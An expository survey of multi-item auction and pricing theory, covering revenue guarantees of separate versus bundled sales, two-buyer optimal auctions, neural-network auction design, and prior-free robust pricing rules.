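A single price cannot guarantee more than half of what separate prices earn. Suppose item two is always worth 1, and item one is worth 100 to one buyer in a hundred and nothing to the rest. Prices of 100 for item one and 1 for item two earn 1.99 per buyer on average, while a single price earns at most 1. Cai and colleagues showed that two price levels always earn at least three-fifths of the average value of a buyer's favourite item. With only two items, separate prices are optimal, so lotteries add nothing.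 Lotteries can still help with three items. In one example, a lottery menu earns 12.25, while item prices earn at most 12, whatever information the seller reveals.

These guarantees weaken when buyers have other sources of information. If each buyer independently already knows all her values with probability ρ, the guarantee for a single price falls from 1/2 to (1 − ρ)/2. It is 3/8 when a quarter of buyers are informed and zero when all of them are, which is the case Hart and Nisan studied.

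## Many independent items: how close simple prices come to the optimum

When an additive buyer's values are independent, the seller can always earn a fixed share of REV, however many items she has, by either pricing each item separately or setting one price for the grand bundle, whichever earns more. Giannakopoulos and Hahn (2026), in *On the Power of Determinism in Multi-Item Auctions*, proved that this share is at least 40%. Either sale alone can earn a tiny share of REV, but the two never do so for the same value distributions.

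### Where each sale fails

Separate prices do badly when each item's value is hard to predict but the total is easy to predict. Suppose a seller has a million items with independent values between 1 and 1,000, and each item is worth t or more with probability 1/t for any t in that range. Every price in the range earns 1 per item on average, so SREV is 1 million. The average value of an item is 1 + ln 1,000, or about 7.9, and the total value almost always falls within 0.2 million of its average of 7.9 million. A bundle priced at 7.7 million therefore nearly always sells, and separate prices earn only about 13% as much as the bundle.

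With more items, the values can range more widely while their total stays predictable, so the loss can grow like the logarithm of the number of items. Giannakopoulos and Hahn proved that it cannot grow faster. With m items, REV is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m times SREV. Separate prices therefore earn at least two thirds of the optimum with two items and at least a quarter with 30.

Bundling does badly when high values are rare and differ greatly in size. Suppose there are 30 items, and item i is worth 2^i with probability 1/2^i and nothing otherwise. Selling each item separately at a price of 2^i earns an average of 1 per item, or 30 in total. This equals the buyer's average value for all the items together, so no mechanism can earn more.

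A bundle priced at 1,000 sells only if the buyer has a positive value for item 9 (worth 512) or a later item, because the first eight items are worth only 510 together. The chance of that is below 1/256, so the expected revenue is less than 4. Huang (2026) shows in *A Bulow–Klemperer Theorem for Bundling and Improved Approximation Bounds for Simple Auctions* that no bundle price earns more than 4, however many such items the seller has. In Hart and Nisan's version, a large number replaces 2, and the bundle earns barely more than a single item does. Relative to the optimum, bundling can never do much worse than this, since Giannakopoulos and Hahn proved that REV is less than m + 1 times BREV.

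### The core and the tail

In 2013, Xinye Li and Andrew Yao introduced the *core and tail* argument, which treats rare high values (the tail) separately from ordinary ones (the core). Moshe Babaioff, Nicole Immorlica, Brendan Lucier and Matthew Weinberg used it in 2014 to prove that REV is at most 6 times the larger of SREV and BREV.

A value is high if it exceeds SREV, the total revenue from the best separate prices. If one item contributes 2% of SREV, its value is high at most 2% of the time, because otherwise the seller could earn more from that item by charging SREV for it. Across all items, these probabilities add up to at most 1, so the buyer has at most one high value on average.

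Telling the seller which values are high cannot lower her optimal revenue. Even with this information, she earns at most the full value of the ordinary items plus the optimal revenue from the high-valued ones.

If k values are high, separate prices earn at least 1/k of the optimum from those items. Each item's high values therefore add to the optimum at most that item's separate revenue times the number of high values the buyer has. When one value is high, the buyer has on average at most one other high value, so this multiplier averages at most 2. Together, the high values contribute at most 2 × SREV.

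Bundling suits the ordinary values because their total has a standard deviation of at most 1.42 × SREV. No ordinary value exceeds SREV, and an item whose separate revenue is r is worth more than t with probability at most r/t, so the variance of its ordinary values is at most 2 × SREV × r. The values are independent, so their variances add up to at most 2 × SREV².

Let C be the average of this total. If C is at most 4 × SREV, then REV is at most 6 × SREV, so separate prices earn at least a sixth of the optimum. If C is larger, the total's standard deviation is at most about 35% of C. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity falls far from its average, the total reaches 2C/5 at least 65% of the time. A bundle priced at 2C/5 therefore earns more than C/4, so C is less than 4 × BREV and REV is less than 6 × BREV.

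In the million-item example, no value is high, because SREV is a million and no item is worth more than 1,000. In the 30-item example, SREV is 30, so every item from the fifth on has a high value whenever it is worth anything. These items account for 26 of the 30 the seller can earn.

The argument relies on independence to keep the total predictable. If the ordinary values all rose and fell together, adding them up would not reduce the uncertainty.

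### From a factor of 6 to 2.5

Ma and Simchi-Levi (2015), in *Reaping the Benefits of Bundling under High Production Costs*, reduced the factor from 6 to 5.2. It stayed there for eleven years, then fell several times in the autumn of 2026. Cogentic, a system that coordinates several AI agents, autonomously found a proof of 3.52 when a group of Google researchers used it. Giannakopoulos and Hahn were finishing a proof of 3.5 at the time, and by November they had reduced their factor to 2.5.

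| Found by | Year | REV is at most this many times the better simple sale | Guaranteed share of REV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babaioff, Immorlica, Lucier and Weinberg | 2014 | 6 | 16.7% |
| Ma and Simchi-Levi | 2015 | 5.2 | 19.2% |
| Google researchers with Cogentic | 2026 | 3.52 | 28.4% |
| Huang | 2026 | 2.645 | 37.8% |
| Giannakopoulos and Hahn | 2026 | 2.5 | 40% |

Giannakopoulos and Hahn refine the split between ordinary and high values by giving each item its own cap. They choose the cap so that the item's value, cut off at the cap, averages exactly what the item earns at its best price. They then prove that

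REV ≤ SREV + the average of (the total excess over the caps − the largest single excess).

If only one value exceeds its cap, the second term is zero, because separate prices already handle a single rare high value. In the running example, each item earns 1/4 and the cap is 0.293. The smaller of the two excesses averages 0.118, so REV is at most 1/4 + 1/4 + 0.118 = 0.618. Its true value is 0.549. The factor of 2.5 follows because the second term never exceeds SREV/6 + 4 × BREV/3.

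### Huang's proof from entropy

Huang's method does not split the values at all. It shows that any menu must leave a certain amount of the buyer's value uncollected.

The buyer's total value S for all the items is the sum of her payment p, her gain u, and the value ℓ of whatever she does not get. The quantity w = p + ℓ therefore equals S − u. If the seller offers only the bundle, at a price of 0.8, then w is 0.8 for every buyer who accepts and S for every buyer who refuses. Average revenue is the average of w minus the average of ℓ. Huang proves that if w varies a lot across buyer types, ℓ must be large.

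The proof measures variation by *cumulative entropy*, defined for a random quantity Z as

L(Z) = −∫ F(t) ln F(t) dt,

where F(t) is the probability that Z is at most t. L(Z) is zero if Z never varies, and adding a constant to Z does not change it. If Z is never negative, L(Z) is at most the average of Z. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Because the values are independent, L(w) is at most the sum of the variations that each item causes by itself, with the other values held fixed and then averaged.
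2. Hold every value fixed except item j's, and let that one rise from 0 to z. Then w rises by the part of z that the buyer does not receive, plus a payment that a truthful sale of item j alone could collect. That payment averages at most the item's separate revenue.
3. Adding up over the items shows that L(w) is at most the average of ℓ plus SREV. Average revenue is therefore at most SREV plus the average of w minus L(w).
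4. The average of w minus L(w) can only grow if w is replaced by something at least as large for every type. Since w never exceeds S, the seller earns at most SREV plus the average of S minus L(S).
5. No bundle price t earns more than BREV, so S exceeds t with probability at most BREV/t. Inserting the largest probabilities this allows gives a limit of BREV × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) on the average of S minus L(S). That sum is π²/6, or about 1.645.

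The result is REV ≤ SREV + (π²/6) × BREV, which gives the factor of 2.645.

A simpler measure of variation, half the average gap between two independent draws, gives 2 in place of π²/6, so the factor is 3. Huang first saw that this measure could work for regular distributions. OpenAI's ChatGPT-6 Astra then extended the argument to irregular distributions and, when Huang suggested trying other measures, developed the entropy version.

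If every item's distribution is regular, selling only the bundle earns at least half of REV. Huang derives this from a theorem about adding a second buyer. No larger share can be guaranteed. Suppose item one's value is uniform between 0.99 and 1, and item two is worth y or more with probability 1/(1 + y). Selling the items separately at 0.99 and 99 earns 0.99 from each, for a total of 1.98. A bundle priced at p above 1 sells only if item two is worth at least p − 1, which happens with probability 1/p, so the bundle never earns more than 1.

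### Sales that defeat both simple options

Aviad Rubinstein showed in 2016 that the factor cannot be below 2, using an example that combines the two kinds of failure in one sale. In a simplified version, the seller has a large group of items like the million above, with values scaled so that their total is almost always close to 1. The group is large enough that separate prices earn almost nothing from it. The seller also has one item that is worth a million with probability one in a million.

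Separate prices earn about 1, nearly all of it from the rare item. The grand bundle also earns about 1, whether the seller charges 1 and sells to everyone or charges a million and sells only to the rare buyer. If she bundles the large group and sells the rare item separately, she earns about 2.

Huang raises the ratio above 2 by adding a third group, on which a bundle earns slightly more than separate prices. In the simplest version, the group has two items, each worth 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 3/5, 1/5, 1/15 and 2/15. Separate prices earn 0.80 from them, and selling the pair at a price of 3 earns 0.84. The large group's total value is scaled to 2, and the rare item's separate revenue to 1.20. Separate prices then earn about 2 in all. The grand bundle also earns about 2, because a higher price loses too many of the buyers who value both items of the pair at zero. Setting one price for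 each of the three groups earns 2 + 0.84 + 1.20 = 4.04, or 2.02 times as much. A more elaborate third group raises the ratio to 2.11.

Giannakopoulos and Hahn reach a gap of 2.19 with an entry fee. A buyer who pays 7 can take any items from one group for free, and buy items from a second group for 1 each and from a third for 15 each. This earns at least 5.50, while separate prices earn about 4.63 from the same items. The rest of the gap comes from a large group of items whose total value is predictable, as in the other examples.

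The worst-case share therefore lies between 40% and about 46%. Giannakopoulos and Hahn expect both limits to improve, because the AI models they used to tune their numbers found slightly better ones, though with arguments they judged too obscure to print. A typical sale can do much better than the worst case. In the running example, bundling is the better simple sale and earns 99% of REV.

### Identically distributed items

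The bundle's worst case is much better when all the items have the same distribution. Kupfer (2016), in *A Note on the Ratio of Revenues*, proved that the bundle then earns at least 55.9% of SREV for any number of items, and that no higher figure holds in general.

For two items with independent values from the same distribution, Hart and Nisan show that selling the bundle earns at least two thirds as much as selling the items separately. If an item sells at most two thirds of the time at its best separate price, the seller can achieve this by charging that price for the pair. Otherwise she can charge twice as much. The bound is tight when each item is worth 1 with probability 2/3 and otherwise nothing. Separate prices then earn 4/3, and the bundle earns 8/9 at a price of either 1 or 2.

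Giannakopoulos and Hahn proved that, for identically distributed items, the bundle alone earns at least 40% of REV, and the better of separate prices and the bundle earns at least 46.5%. In the worst example found so far, a two-item sale constructed by Ma and Simchi-Levi, the better of the two still earns about 84% of what a seller can get by offering both single items and the pair. They also give a simpler example with a 10% loss, in which each item is worth 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/9, 4/9 and 4/9. Separate prices and the bundle both earn 16/9, about 1.78, while offering single items at 2 and the pair at 3 earns about 1.98.

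For two identically distributed items, Hart and Nisan showed that the worst ratio of REV to SREV lies between 1.278 and 1.368. Giannakopoulos and Hahn later proved that it is exactly 1 + W(1/e), or about 1.2785, where W(1/e) is the number w that satisfies we^w = 1/e. Selling the two items separately therefore always earns at least 78.2% of the optimum.

The worst case is again a distribution where every price in its range earns the same expected revenue. Suppose each of two items is worth between 1 and 3.59, and a price t in that range sells with probability 1/t. Selling the items separately earns 2 in total. A bundle priced at 4.59, the lowest value plus the highest, sells 55.7% of the time and earns 2.557.

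The figure 3.59 comes from maximizing the bundle's percentage gain over separate prices. If x is the lowest value divided by the highest, the bundle at that price earns a fraction x ln(1/x)/(1 + x) more than separate prices. This fraction is largest when ln(1/x) = 1 + x, which gives x = 0.278 and 1/x = 3.59. The extra revenue is then also 27.8%.

To prove that no distribution does worse, Giannakopoulos and Hahn treat the distribution as an unknown and let values take K + 1 evenly spaced levels from 0 to 1. They find the exact worst case for every K, using flows between types like those in the optimal-transport method. With only the values 0 and 1, selling the items separately loses no revenue. With 0, 1/2 and 1, REV can be at most 12.5% above SREV, and this bound approaches 27.8% as K grows.

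If the two items are independent but have different distributions, the exact fraction of REV that separate prices guarantee is still unknown. Hart and Reny proved that it is at least 62%, and at least 73% if both distributions are regular.

### What the seller still needs from the prior

To sell the items separately, the seller needs only the best price for each one, but to price the bundle well, she needs the distribution of the buyer's total value. If the values are independent, the items' own distributions determine the distribution of the total, but finding the exact best bundle price is #P-hard, as Chen and colleagues note. She can estimate the distribution of the total by repeatedly drawing a random value for each item and adding the values up.

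The core and tail argument shows that a seller with much less information can still guarantee a sixth of the optimum. She needs to know each item's best price, the revenue from that price, and C, the average total of the ordinary values. If C is at most 4 × SREV, she sells the items separately, and otherwise she offers the bundle for 2C/5. In the million-item example, this rule sets a bundle price of about 3.2 million, which is safe but earns less than half of what a seller who knew the total's distribution could earn.

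She also has to know that the values are independent, because the guarantee fails for some correlated distributions.

### Several buyers and other kinds of value

As Cai, Li and Wu (2026) review in *Artificial Currency and Separate Selling*, the seller can again secure a fixed share of the optimum with several additive buyers and independent values by using the better of two sales. One is to sell each item in its own optimal auction. The other is to charge each buyer an entry fee, which may depend on the other buyers' reports, and then hold a second-price auction for each item. With a single buyer, there are no rival bids, so the items are free after the entry fee, which is then a price for the grand bundle.

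The result also holds for one buyer with *subadditive* values, meaning that a set of items is never worth more to her than its parts are worth separately. This covers a buyer who wants only one item.

Cai and colleagues use a similar pair of mechanisms when the seller wants to help the buyers instead of earning money from them, and any payments are wasted, like time spent in a queue. The seller can screen buyers item by item with these payments, or give each buyer a budget of artificial currency to spread across the items. In some cases, either approach alone achieves only a tiny share of the best possible benefit to buyers. With additive buyers, the better of the two achieves a share arbitrarily close to one third.

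The guarantee fails when items make each other more valuable. In *Simple and Approximately Optimal Pricing for Proportional Complementarities*, Cai, Devanur and colleagues (2019) return to the example of n items where item i is worth 2ⁱ with probability 1/2ⁱ, but assume that having item 1 multiplies the value of every other item by about n. Selling each item at its own best price earns n, and selling the grand bundle earns at most a small multiple of n. Giving item 1 away and multiplying the other prices by n earns nearly n².

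## Two buyers and two items: competition across items

A seller with one buyer can put any offers she likes on her menu, because the buyer will take only one of them. With two buyers, each chooses from a menu whose prices depend on the other's report, and the menus must never lead both buyers to take the same item. If both menus offer item one for 0.5, two buyers who each value it at 0.8 will both take it, but the seller has only one copy.

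*GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) explains why the seller can't fix the clash by cutting each buyer's chance of getting an item whenever both choose it. A buyer's report sets the prices on her rival's menu, so she could exaggerate her value for the item to push her rival into choosing something else and escape the cut. Separate second-price auctions avoid the clash because each buyer's price for an item is the other's value for it, and only the buyer who values it more wants it at that price. The seller wants to find other menus that never clash and earn more than these auctions.

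### When to split the pair

Okada and Mikami (2026), in *Revenue-optimal auctions for two additive bidders with two uniformly valued items*, solved one such case exactly. Their two additive buyers have four independent values, each uniform on [c, c + 1]. This is the running example with a second buyer and a constant c added to every value. If c is at least 91/15, or about 6.07, the best dominant-strategy auction follows three rules:

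- If each buyer values a different item over 1/3 more than the other buyer does, each gets the item on which she leads.
- Otherwise, the buyer with the higher total gets both items.
- If neither total exceeds a reserve, the seller keeps both items.

When the rival's total value for the two items is above the reserve, a buyer can buy one item for the rival's value for it plus 1/3, or both items for the rival's total value. The pair therefore costs 2/3 less than the two items bought separately.

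Suppose c = 10, buyer A has type (10.9, 10.2), and buyer B has type (10.4, 10.8). The reserve is about 20.05, so it has no effect.

| Offer | Price for A | A's gain | Price for B | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item one | 10.733 | 0.167 | 11.233 | −0.833 |
| Item two | 11.133 | −0.933 | 10.533 | 0.267 |
| Both items | 21.200 | −0.100 | 21.100 | 0.100 |

A values item one 0.5 more than B does, and B values item two 0.6 more than A does, so the items go to different buyers and the seller earns 21.27. Two second-price auctions would allocate the items the same way but earn 20.6. If B's value for item two were 10.5, A would get both items for 20.9, even though B would still value item two 0.3 more than A does.

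The 1/3 is a penalty for splitting the pair. With no penalty, the rule becomes two separate second-price auctions, which earn 20.667 on average when c = 10. With a penalty of 1, the seller never splits the pair and earns 20.767. The penalty of 1/3 earns 20.786. Philippe Jehiel and colleagues found in 2007 that 1/3 was the best penalty within a family of similar auctions. Okada and Mikami later proved that no other dominant-strategy auction does better, even one that uses lotteries or treats the two buyers differently.

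Their proof gives each buyer a virtual value for each item. Where one buyer takes both items, the two buyers have equal virtual values for each item, so moving an item between them would not change the total virtual value. Where the items go to different buyers, let c + x be the value for item one of the buyer who gets it, and c + y the other buyer's value for it. Their virtual values for item one are then c + 3x/2 − 1/2 and c + 3y/2, and the first is larger exactly when x − y exceeds 1/3. Okada and Mikami also verified the theorem in the proof assistant Lean.

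The reserve equals the best price for the pair when there is only one buyer, just as Myerson's reserve for one item doesn't change with more buyers. It has little effect here. With c = 10, both totals fall below it in about 1.5 of every million auctions, and it adds about 0.00001 to average revenue. The proof requires c to be large so that virtual values stay nonnegative on the items the seller sells. Okada and Mikami do not claim that 91/15 is the exact limit, and the same auction may be optimal for c as low as 5/4. Below that, the reserve starts to interfere with the splitting rule.

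### Values that start at zero

If the seller must sell both items, the splitting rule without a reserve is optimal for every c and earns 2c + 637/810. At c = 0 this is about 0.786, which is more than the 2/3 from two second-price auctions but less than the 5/6 (about 0.833) from running Myerson's auction separately for each item. Myerson's auctions can earn more because each may leave its item unsold, which happens a quarter of the time. At c = 10, separate auctions gain nothing from this option, because every virtual value for a single item is at least 9.

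Nobody has found the optimal auction for c = 0. Several groups have trained neural networks to look for it.

*RegretNet*, by Paul Dütting and colleagues, learns who gets each item and what each buyer pays. Its training rewards revenue and penalizes whatever a buyer could gain by lying, so some incentive to lie can remain.

*AMenuNet*, by Zhijian Duan and colleagues, searches only among *affine maximizers*. An affine maximizer attaches a fixed bonus or penalty to each possible allocation, adds the buyers' reported values, and picks the allocation with the highest total. Each buyer pays the amount by which her presence lowers the rest of that total, so truthful reporting is a dominant strategy. Okada and Mikami's auction is an affine maximizer with a penalty of 1/3 for splitting the items between the buyers and a bonus equal to the reserve when the seller keeps both.

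Wang and colleagues' system, *GemNet*, produces an exactly truthful auction. It learns a menu for each buyer that depends only on the other buyer's report. Training penalizes menus that clash, and a final step removes the remaining clashes by raising the prices of the offers that cause them. This step works on a grid of types, with a safety margin wide enough to cover the types in between.

| Auction for two buyers, two items, values uniform on [0,1] | Average revenue |
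|---|---|
| Separate second-price auctions | 0.667 |
| Best auction that always sells both items | 0.786 |
| Separate Myerson auctions | 0.833 |
| AMenuNet | 0.863 |
| Best auction found with a split penalty and reserves | 0.871 |
| GemNet | 0.876 to 0.878 |
| Upper limit for any dominant-strategy auction | 0.892 |
| RegretNet (not exactly truthful) | 0.908 |

*Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design* (Jiang, Parkes and Wang, 2026) derives the upper limit from flows between types, as in the one-buyer proofs. Any flow that balances at every type gives each buyer virtual values, and no dominant-strategy auction can earn more than the expected total of the highest positive virtual values. A neural network generates the flows, and its design makes every flow balance, so even a badly trained network gives a valid limit. The limit falls from 1.186 on a 2 × 2 grid of values to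 0.944 on a 10 × 10 grid and 0.892 on a 50 × 50 grid.

RegretNet therefore earns at least 0.016 more than any exactly truthful auction can, by letting buyers gain slightly from lying. The measured gain is only about 0.001, but the true gain may be larger, because Wang and colleagues estimate it by searching for profitable lies and could miss the best ones.

GemNet's revenue is probably close to the optimum. With two buyers, the upper bound from Jiang and colleagues' method is 1.8% above GemNet's revenue. The method overshoots by about as much in the running example with one buyer, where its bound on a 50 × 50 grid is 0.558, 1.6% above the true optimum of 0.549. AMenuNet's shortfall is partly due to training, since the auction that earns 0.871 is also an affine maximizer. Two separate Myerson auctions earn at least 93% of the optimum.

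### Working with averages

The seller's problem is easier if she requires only Bayesian truthfulness, because each buyer then cares only about her average chance of getting each item. Suppose ten buyers compete for two items, and each item has ten possible values. Each buyer has 100 possible types, so there are 10²⁰ possible lists of reports. A linear program that fixes an allocation for each list is far too large to solve. A program that fixes only the averages needs three numbers (two chances and a payment) for each type of each buyer, or 3,000 in all.

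The difficulty is that the averages must come from a real allocation. Take two buyers and one item, with each buyer equally likely to be a high or a low type. The seller cannot promise each high type a 90% chance of winning. Each buyer would then win as a high type 45% of the time, for a total of 90%, but at least one buyer is high only 75% of the time. Kim Border worked out the full set of such conditions for one item in 1991. Their number grows exponentially, so the seller cannot simply list them in her program.

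Cai, Daskalakis and Weinberg (2012), in *Optimal Multi-Dimensional Mechanism Design*, showed that a seller can find an auction whose revenue is as close to the Bayesian optimum as she likes if she can quickly find the allocation with the highest total value when buyers' values are known. They used a program solver, which needs only a procedure that checks whether a proposed set of average allocations is possible and, if not, finds a condition that it breaks. They built this procedure from one that finds the highest-value allocation.

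The auction they find resembles Myerson's. It converts each buyer's reported type into a list of virtual values, and chooses the allocation with the highest total virtual value. With additive buyers and no other restrictions, each item goes to the buyer with the highest virtual value for it, unless every virtual value is negative. The auction differs from Myerson's in three ways:

- A buyer's virtual value for item one may depend on her value for item two.
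- An algorithm computes the conversion, and no general formula for it exists.
- The auction may choose at random among several conversions.

The method also works when some combinations of allocations aren't allowed. In one of Cai and colleagues' examples, the items are appointments with doctors, and no patient may have two appointments with the same doctor or two that overlap. The running time grows with the number of types each buyer may have, and that number still grows exponentially with the number of items.

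### What dominant strategies cost

A seller of one item loses no revenue by requiring dominant strategies. *On Solutions for the Maximum Revenue Multi-item Auction* (Yao 2016) showed that a seller of two items can lose revenue this way, even when all values are independent.

In his example, two buyers each value each of two items at 1 or 2 with equal probability. Selling the items separately earns 3, and selling them only as a pair earns about 2.81. The best dominant-strategy auction earns 3.125 by offering a buyer both items for 3 if her rival values both at 1, and otherwise selling each item for 2. The best Bayesian auction earns 3.1875, 2% more than the best dominant-strategy auction.

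The extra revenue comes from cases where both buyers have type (1,2) or both have type (2,1). If both are (1,2), neither will pay 2 for item one, so the dominant-strategy auction leaves it unsold and collects 2. The Bayesian auction charges each buyer 1.5 for a 50% chance of getting both items, so it collects 3.

This offer gives a buyer of type (2,2) a reason to lie. If her rival is (1,2), she can pose as (1,2) and pay 1.5 for a half chance of items worth 4 to her, gaining 0.5. If her rival is (2,1), she gains the same by posing as (2,1). A dominant-strategy auction would have to leave her a surplus of 0.5 against either rival, which costs the seller exactly what the extra sales bring in. In a Bayesian auction, she has to choose her lie before she knows which rival she faces, so each lie works only half the time. The seller can therefore deter both lies by charging her 3.75 for the pair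 instead of 4, which leaves her 0.25 against either rival.

Yao found the exact optimum under both kinds of truthfulness for two items and any number of buyers, when all values are independent and take the same two levels with the same probabilities. The two optima are equal only when selling the items separately is optimal. Yao also found a gap of about 2% when values are uniform on two separate intervals, [a, a + 1] and [2a, 2a + 1], for large a. Okada and Mikami leave open whether a Bayesian auction could beat theirs.

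Yao's earlier paper, *An n-to-1 Bidder Reduction for Multi-item Auctions and its Applications* (2014), proved that when all values are independent, the best Bayesian auction earns at most nine times as much as the best dominant-strategy auction. If the buyers' values are correlated, side bets can make this ratio unlimited even with one item.

Requiring dominant strategies also makes the optimum harder to compute. For two items with independent, identically distributed values, the linear program over averages quickly finds the best Bayesian revenue for any number of buyers and possible values. Liu and colleagues proved that finding the best dominant-strategy revenue in the same case is #P-hard. Averages are not enough for dominant strategies, because truthful reporting must be best for every list of rivals' reports. The problem becomes easy if either the number of buyers or the number of possible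 values is fixed.

### Values with only two levels

Liu and colleagues also found the best dominant-strategy auction for any number of buyers and items when each value is independently low or high, with the same probabilities for every buyer and item. If any buyer reports a high value for an item, the seller sells it at that value to one of the buyers who did. She then has to decide what to do with the items that every buyer values at the low level.

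For each buyer, the seller counts the items that only that buyer values highly. The buyer with the largest count gets all the leftover items if that count reaches a minimum. Otherwise the seller keeps them.

Suppose there are four items, and each value is 1 or 2 with equal probability. Buyer A values items one and two at 2, buyer B values item three at 2, and all other values are 1. A's count of high values is 2 and B's is 1, so A gets item four. A pays a single price for items one, two and four, which are worth 5 to her. The price is 1 for each of the three items, plus the smallest count with which she would still have won. That count is 1 if the auction breaks ties in her favour and 2 otherwise, so she pays 4 or 5. B pays 2 for item three.

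If ties go against A, she could lower B's count by claiming that she also values item three at 2. This would cut her price by 1, but she would pay 2 for item three, which is worth 1 to her, so she would gain nothing. Liu and colleagues proved that no dominant-strategy auction earns more, with or without lotteries.

Mertzanidis and Terzoglou solved the Bayesian version of this problem, again for any number of buyers and items. For two items, they also solved the cases in which either the buyers or the items have different distributions. When the items' distributions differ, the solution takes seven forms, depending on the probabilities and the number of buyers.

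Yao's two-level formulas also show when separate sale is optimal. If low and high values are equally likely, the high value must be at least three times the low one. *Optimality of Separate Selling with Finite-Support Values* (Mikami, 2026) extends this to items with any finite number of possible values, provided at least two items have a positive value below their highest. With two or more buyers, separate sale is then optimal if and only if pricing every item at its highest possible value is optimal for a seller facing a single buyer. This condition is the same for both kinds of truthfulness.

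For regular distributions, this comes down to a short test. For each item, let v be the highest possible value, w the second highest, and p and r their probabilities. Separate sale is optimal exactly when the sum over all items of

r·w / (p·(v − w))

is at most 1. If two items are each worth 1 or b with equal probability, the sum is 2/(b − 1), which gives Yao's threshold of b = 3. With 30 such items, b would have to be at least 31.

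The condition is strict because selling an item below its highest value leaves a gain to buyers who value it more. When two buyers tie for one item, the seller can recover part of that gain by breaking the tie based on their reports for a different item. This is possible with two buyers or 200, so the test does not depend on the number of buyers. Separate sale still comes closer to the optimum as the number of buyers grows, because each item is more likely to have a buyer with the highest value for it.

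In 2022, Alexander Kolesnikov and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, selling items separately is not optimal in Bayesian auctions with continuous values. Their result assumes that values are independent across items, and a seller who does not know how the values are related faces a different problem.

### What the buyers believe and what the seller knows

Yao's Bayesian auction earns its extra 2% only if the buyers hold the right beliefs. A buyer of type (2,2) is indifferent between telling the truth and posing as (1,2), because she thinks rivals of type (1,2) and (2,1) are equally likely. If she thinks (1,2) is even slightly more likely, she does better by lying. A dominant-strategy auction removes this risk, but its design still depends on the seller's prior. The split penalty of 1/3 and the reserve in Okada and Mikami's auction are optimal only because the values are uniform.

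Chung and Ely's 2007 theorem gives a seller of one item a reason to use dominant strategies even though they can reduce her revenue. Under its regularity condition, there are beliefs for which no mechanism earns more than the best dominant-strategy auction, so a seller who knows nothing about buyers' beliefs can't guarantee herself more. The argument relies on there being one item, because then the lie that tempts a buyer is always to pose as the next lower type, whatever her rivals report.

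Yi-Chun Chen and Jiangtao Li proved in 2018 that this argument works, again under regularity, in any setting where each type's most tempting lies stay the same whatever the other buyers report. When those lies change with the reports, a mechanism that is not truthful in dominant strategies can sometimes guarantee more. Their counterexamples include a trade in which neither party is fixed in advance as the buyer or the seller. With two items, the most tempting lie can easily change. In Yao's example, a buyer of type (2,2) wants to pose as (1,2) against one rival and as (2,1) against another, so Chen and Li's theorem does not justify dominant strategies there.

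A seller may also distrust her own prior. Bachrach, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Revenue Guarantee Equivalence between Dominant-Strategy and Bayesian Mechanisms*, study auctions in which she has only limited information about the distributions of the buyers' values. They show that a second-price auction, with a random reserve or no reserve, guarantees her as much revenue in the worst case as she could get from Bayesian mechanisms.

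## No distribution at all: three worst-case criteria and the prices they select

Without a prior, a seller cannot compute virtual values or the expected revenue of a menu. Suppose she has one item and one buyer, and knows only that the buyer's value lies somewhere between 1 and h. She can still ask how badly each selling rule could turn out. Let M(F) be the average revenue of a mechanism M when the value comes from a distribution F, and let OPT(F) be the most that any mechanism could earn from F. The three worst-case criteria choose M as follows, with F ranging over every distribution on [1, h]:

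- *Max-min revenue*, the highest guaranteed revenue: max over M of min over F of M(F).
- *Max-min ratio*, the highest guaranteed share of the optimum: max over M of min over F of M(F)/OPT(F).
- *Min-max regret*, the smallest worst-case shortfall: min over M of max over F of OPT(F) − M(F).

Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes trace the three criteria to Abraham Wald in the 1940s, Richard Karp in 1992 and Leonard Savage in 1951 (*The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making*, 2024).

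To find a rule's worst case over all distributions, the seller only has to check each value v. If F puts all its probability on v, OPT(F) is v, because a seller who knew the value would charge exactly that. A guarantee for every distribution must therefore hold for every value. Conversely, a rule that earns at least 30% of v for every v earns at least 30% of the average value under any distribution, and so at least 30% of OPT(F), which is never more than the average value. The same reasoning works for shortfalls.

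### One item worth between 1 and h

Hartline solves this problem under all three criteria. He treats each as a game in which the seller chooses how to set her price and an imaginary opponent, called nature, chooses the buyer's value.

Max-min revenue selects a price of 1. The buyer always accepts it, and no rule can guarantee more, because the value might be 1.

Under the max-min ratio criterion, the seller sets a random price. Let ρ = 1/(1 + ln h). The seller charges 1 with probability ρ, and otherwise draws a price p between 1 and h with density ρ/p. A buyer with value v accepts any price up to v. The price of 1 adds ρ to her average payment, and prices between 1 and v add the integral of p · ρ/p = ρ over that range, which is ρ(v − 1). Her average payment is therefore ρ + ρ(v − 1) = ρv, so the seller collects the same share ρ of her value for every v between 1 and h.

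No rule guarantees a share larger than ρ. Suppose the value has density ρ/v between 1 and h, and equals h with the remaining probability ρ. Every price then collects a share ρ of the value on average, and so does every mixture of prices. A rule that collected a share above ρ at every value would also average more than ρ, which is impossible.

Min-max regret selects a different random price, which Dirk Bergemann and Karl Schlag found in 2008. The seller draws the price p between h/e and h with density 1/p, where e is about 2.718. A buyer with value v above h/e pays v − h/e on average, so the shortfall is h/e. A buyer with a lower value pays nothing, so the shortfall is her whole value, which is less than h/e.

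Again, nature can hold every other rule to the same result. Let the value be t or more with probability (h/e)/t, for t between h/e and h. No price earns more than h/e on average, but the average value is 2h/e, so every rule falls short by at least h/e. (Hartline assumes that h is at least e. For a narrower range, h/e would lie below 1 and the solution changes.)

For a value between 1 and 10, the rules compare as follows.

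| Rule | Guaranteed revenue | Guaranteed share | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min revenue: charge 1 | 1 | 10% | 9 |
| Max-min ratio: charge 1 with probability 0.30, otherwise a random price up to 10 | 0.30 | 30% | 6.97 |
| Min-max regret: random price between 3.68 and 10 | 0 | 0% | 3.68 |

### Why a random price helps

A seller who knows the distribution gains nothing by drawing her price at random, but one who doesn't know it can gain a lot. Any fixed price p has two bad cases. If the buyer's value is just below p, the seller loses the sale and earns almost p less than she could have. If the value is 10, the highest possible, she earns 10 − p less than she could have. The best fixed price is therefore 5, which limits her worst-case loss to 5.

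Suppose she tosses a coin to choose between prices of 4.44 and 6.67 instead. A buyer with a value just below 4.44 never buys, so the shortfall is 4.44. A buyer with a value just below 6.67 pays 4.44 half the time, or 2.22 on average, so the shortfall is again 4.44. A buyer with value 10 pays 5.56 on average, which also leaves a shortfall of 4.44.

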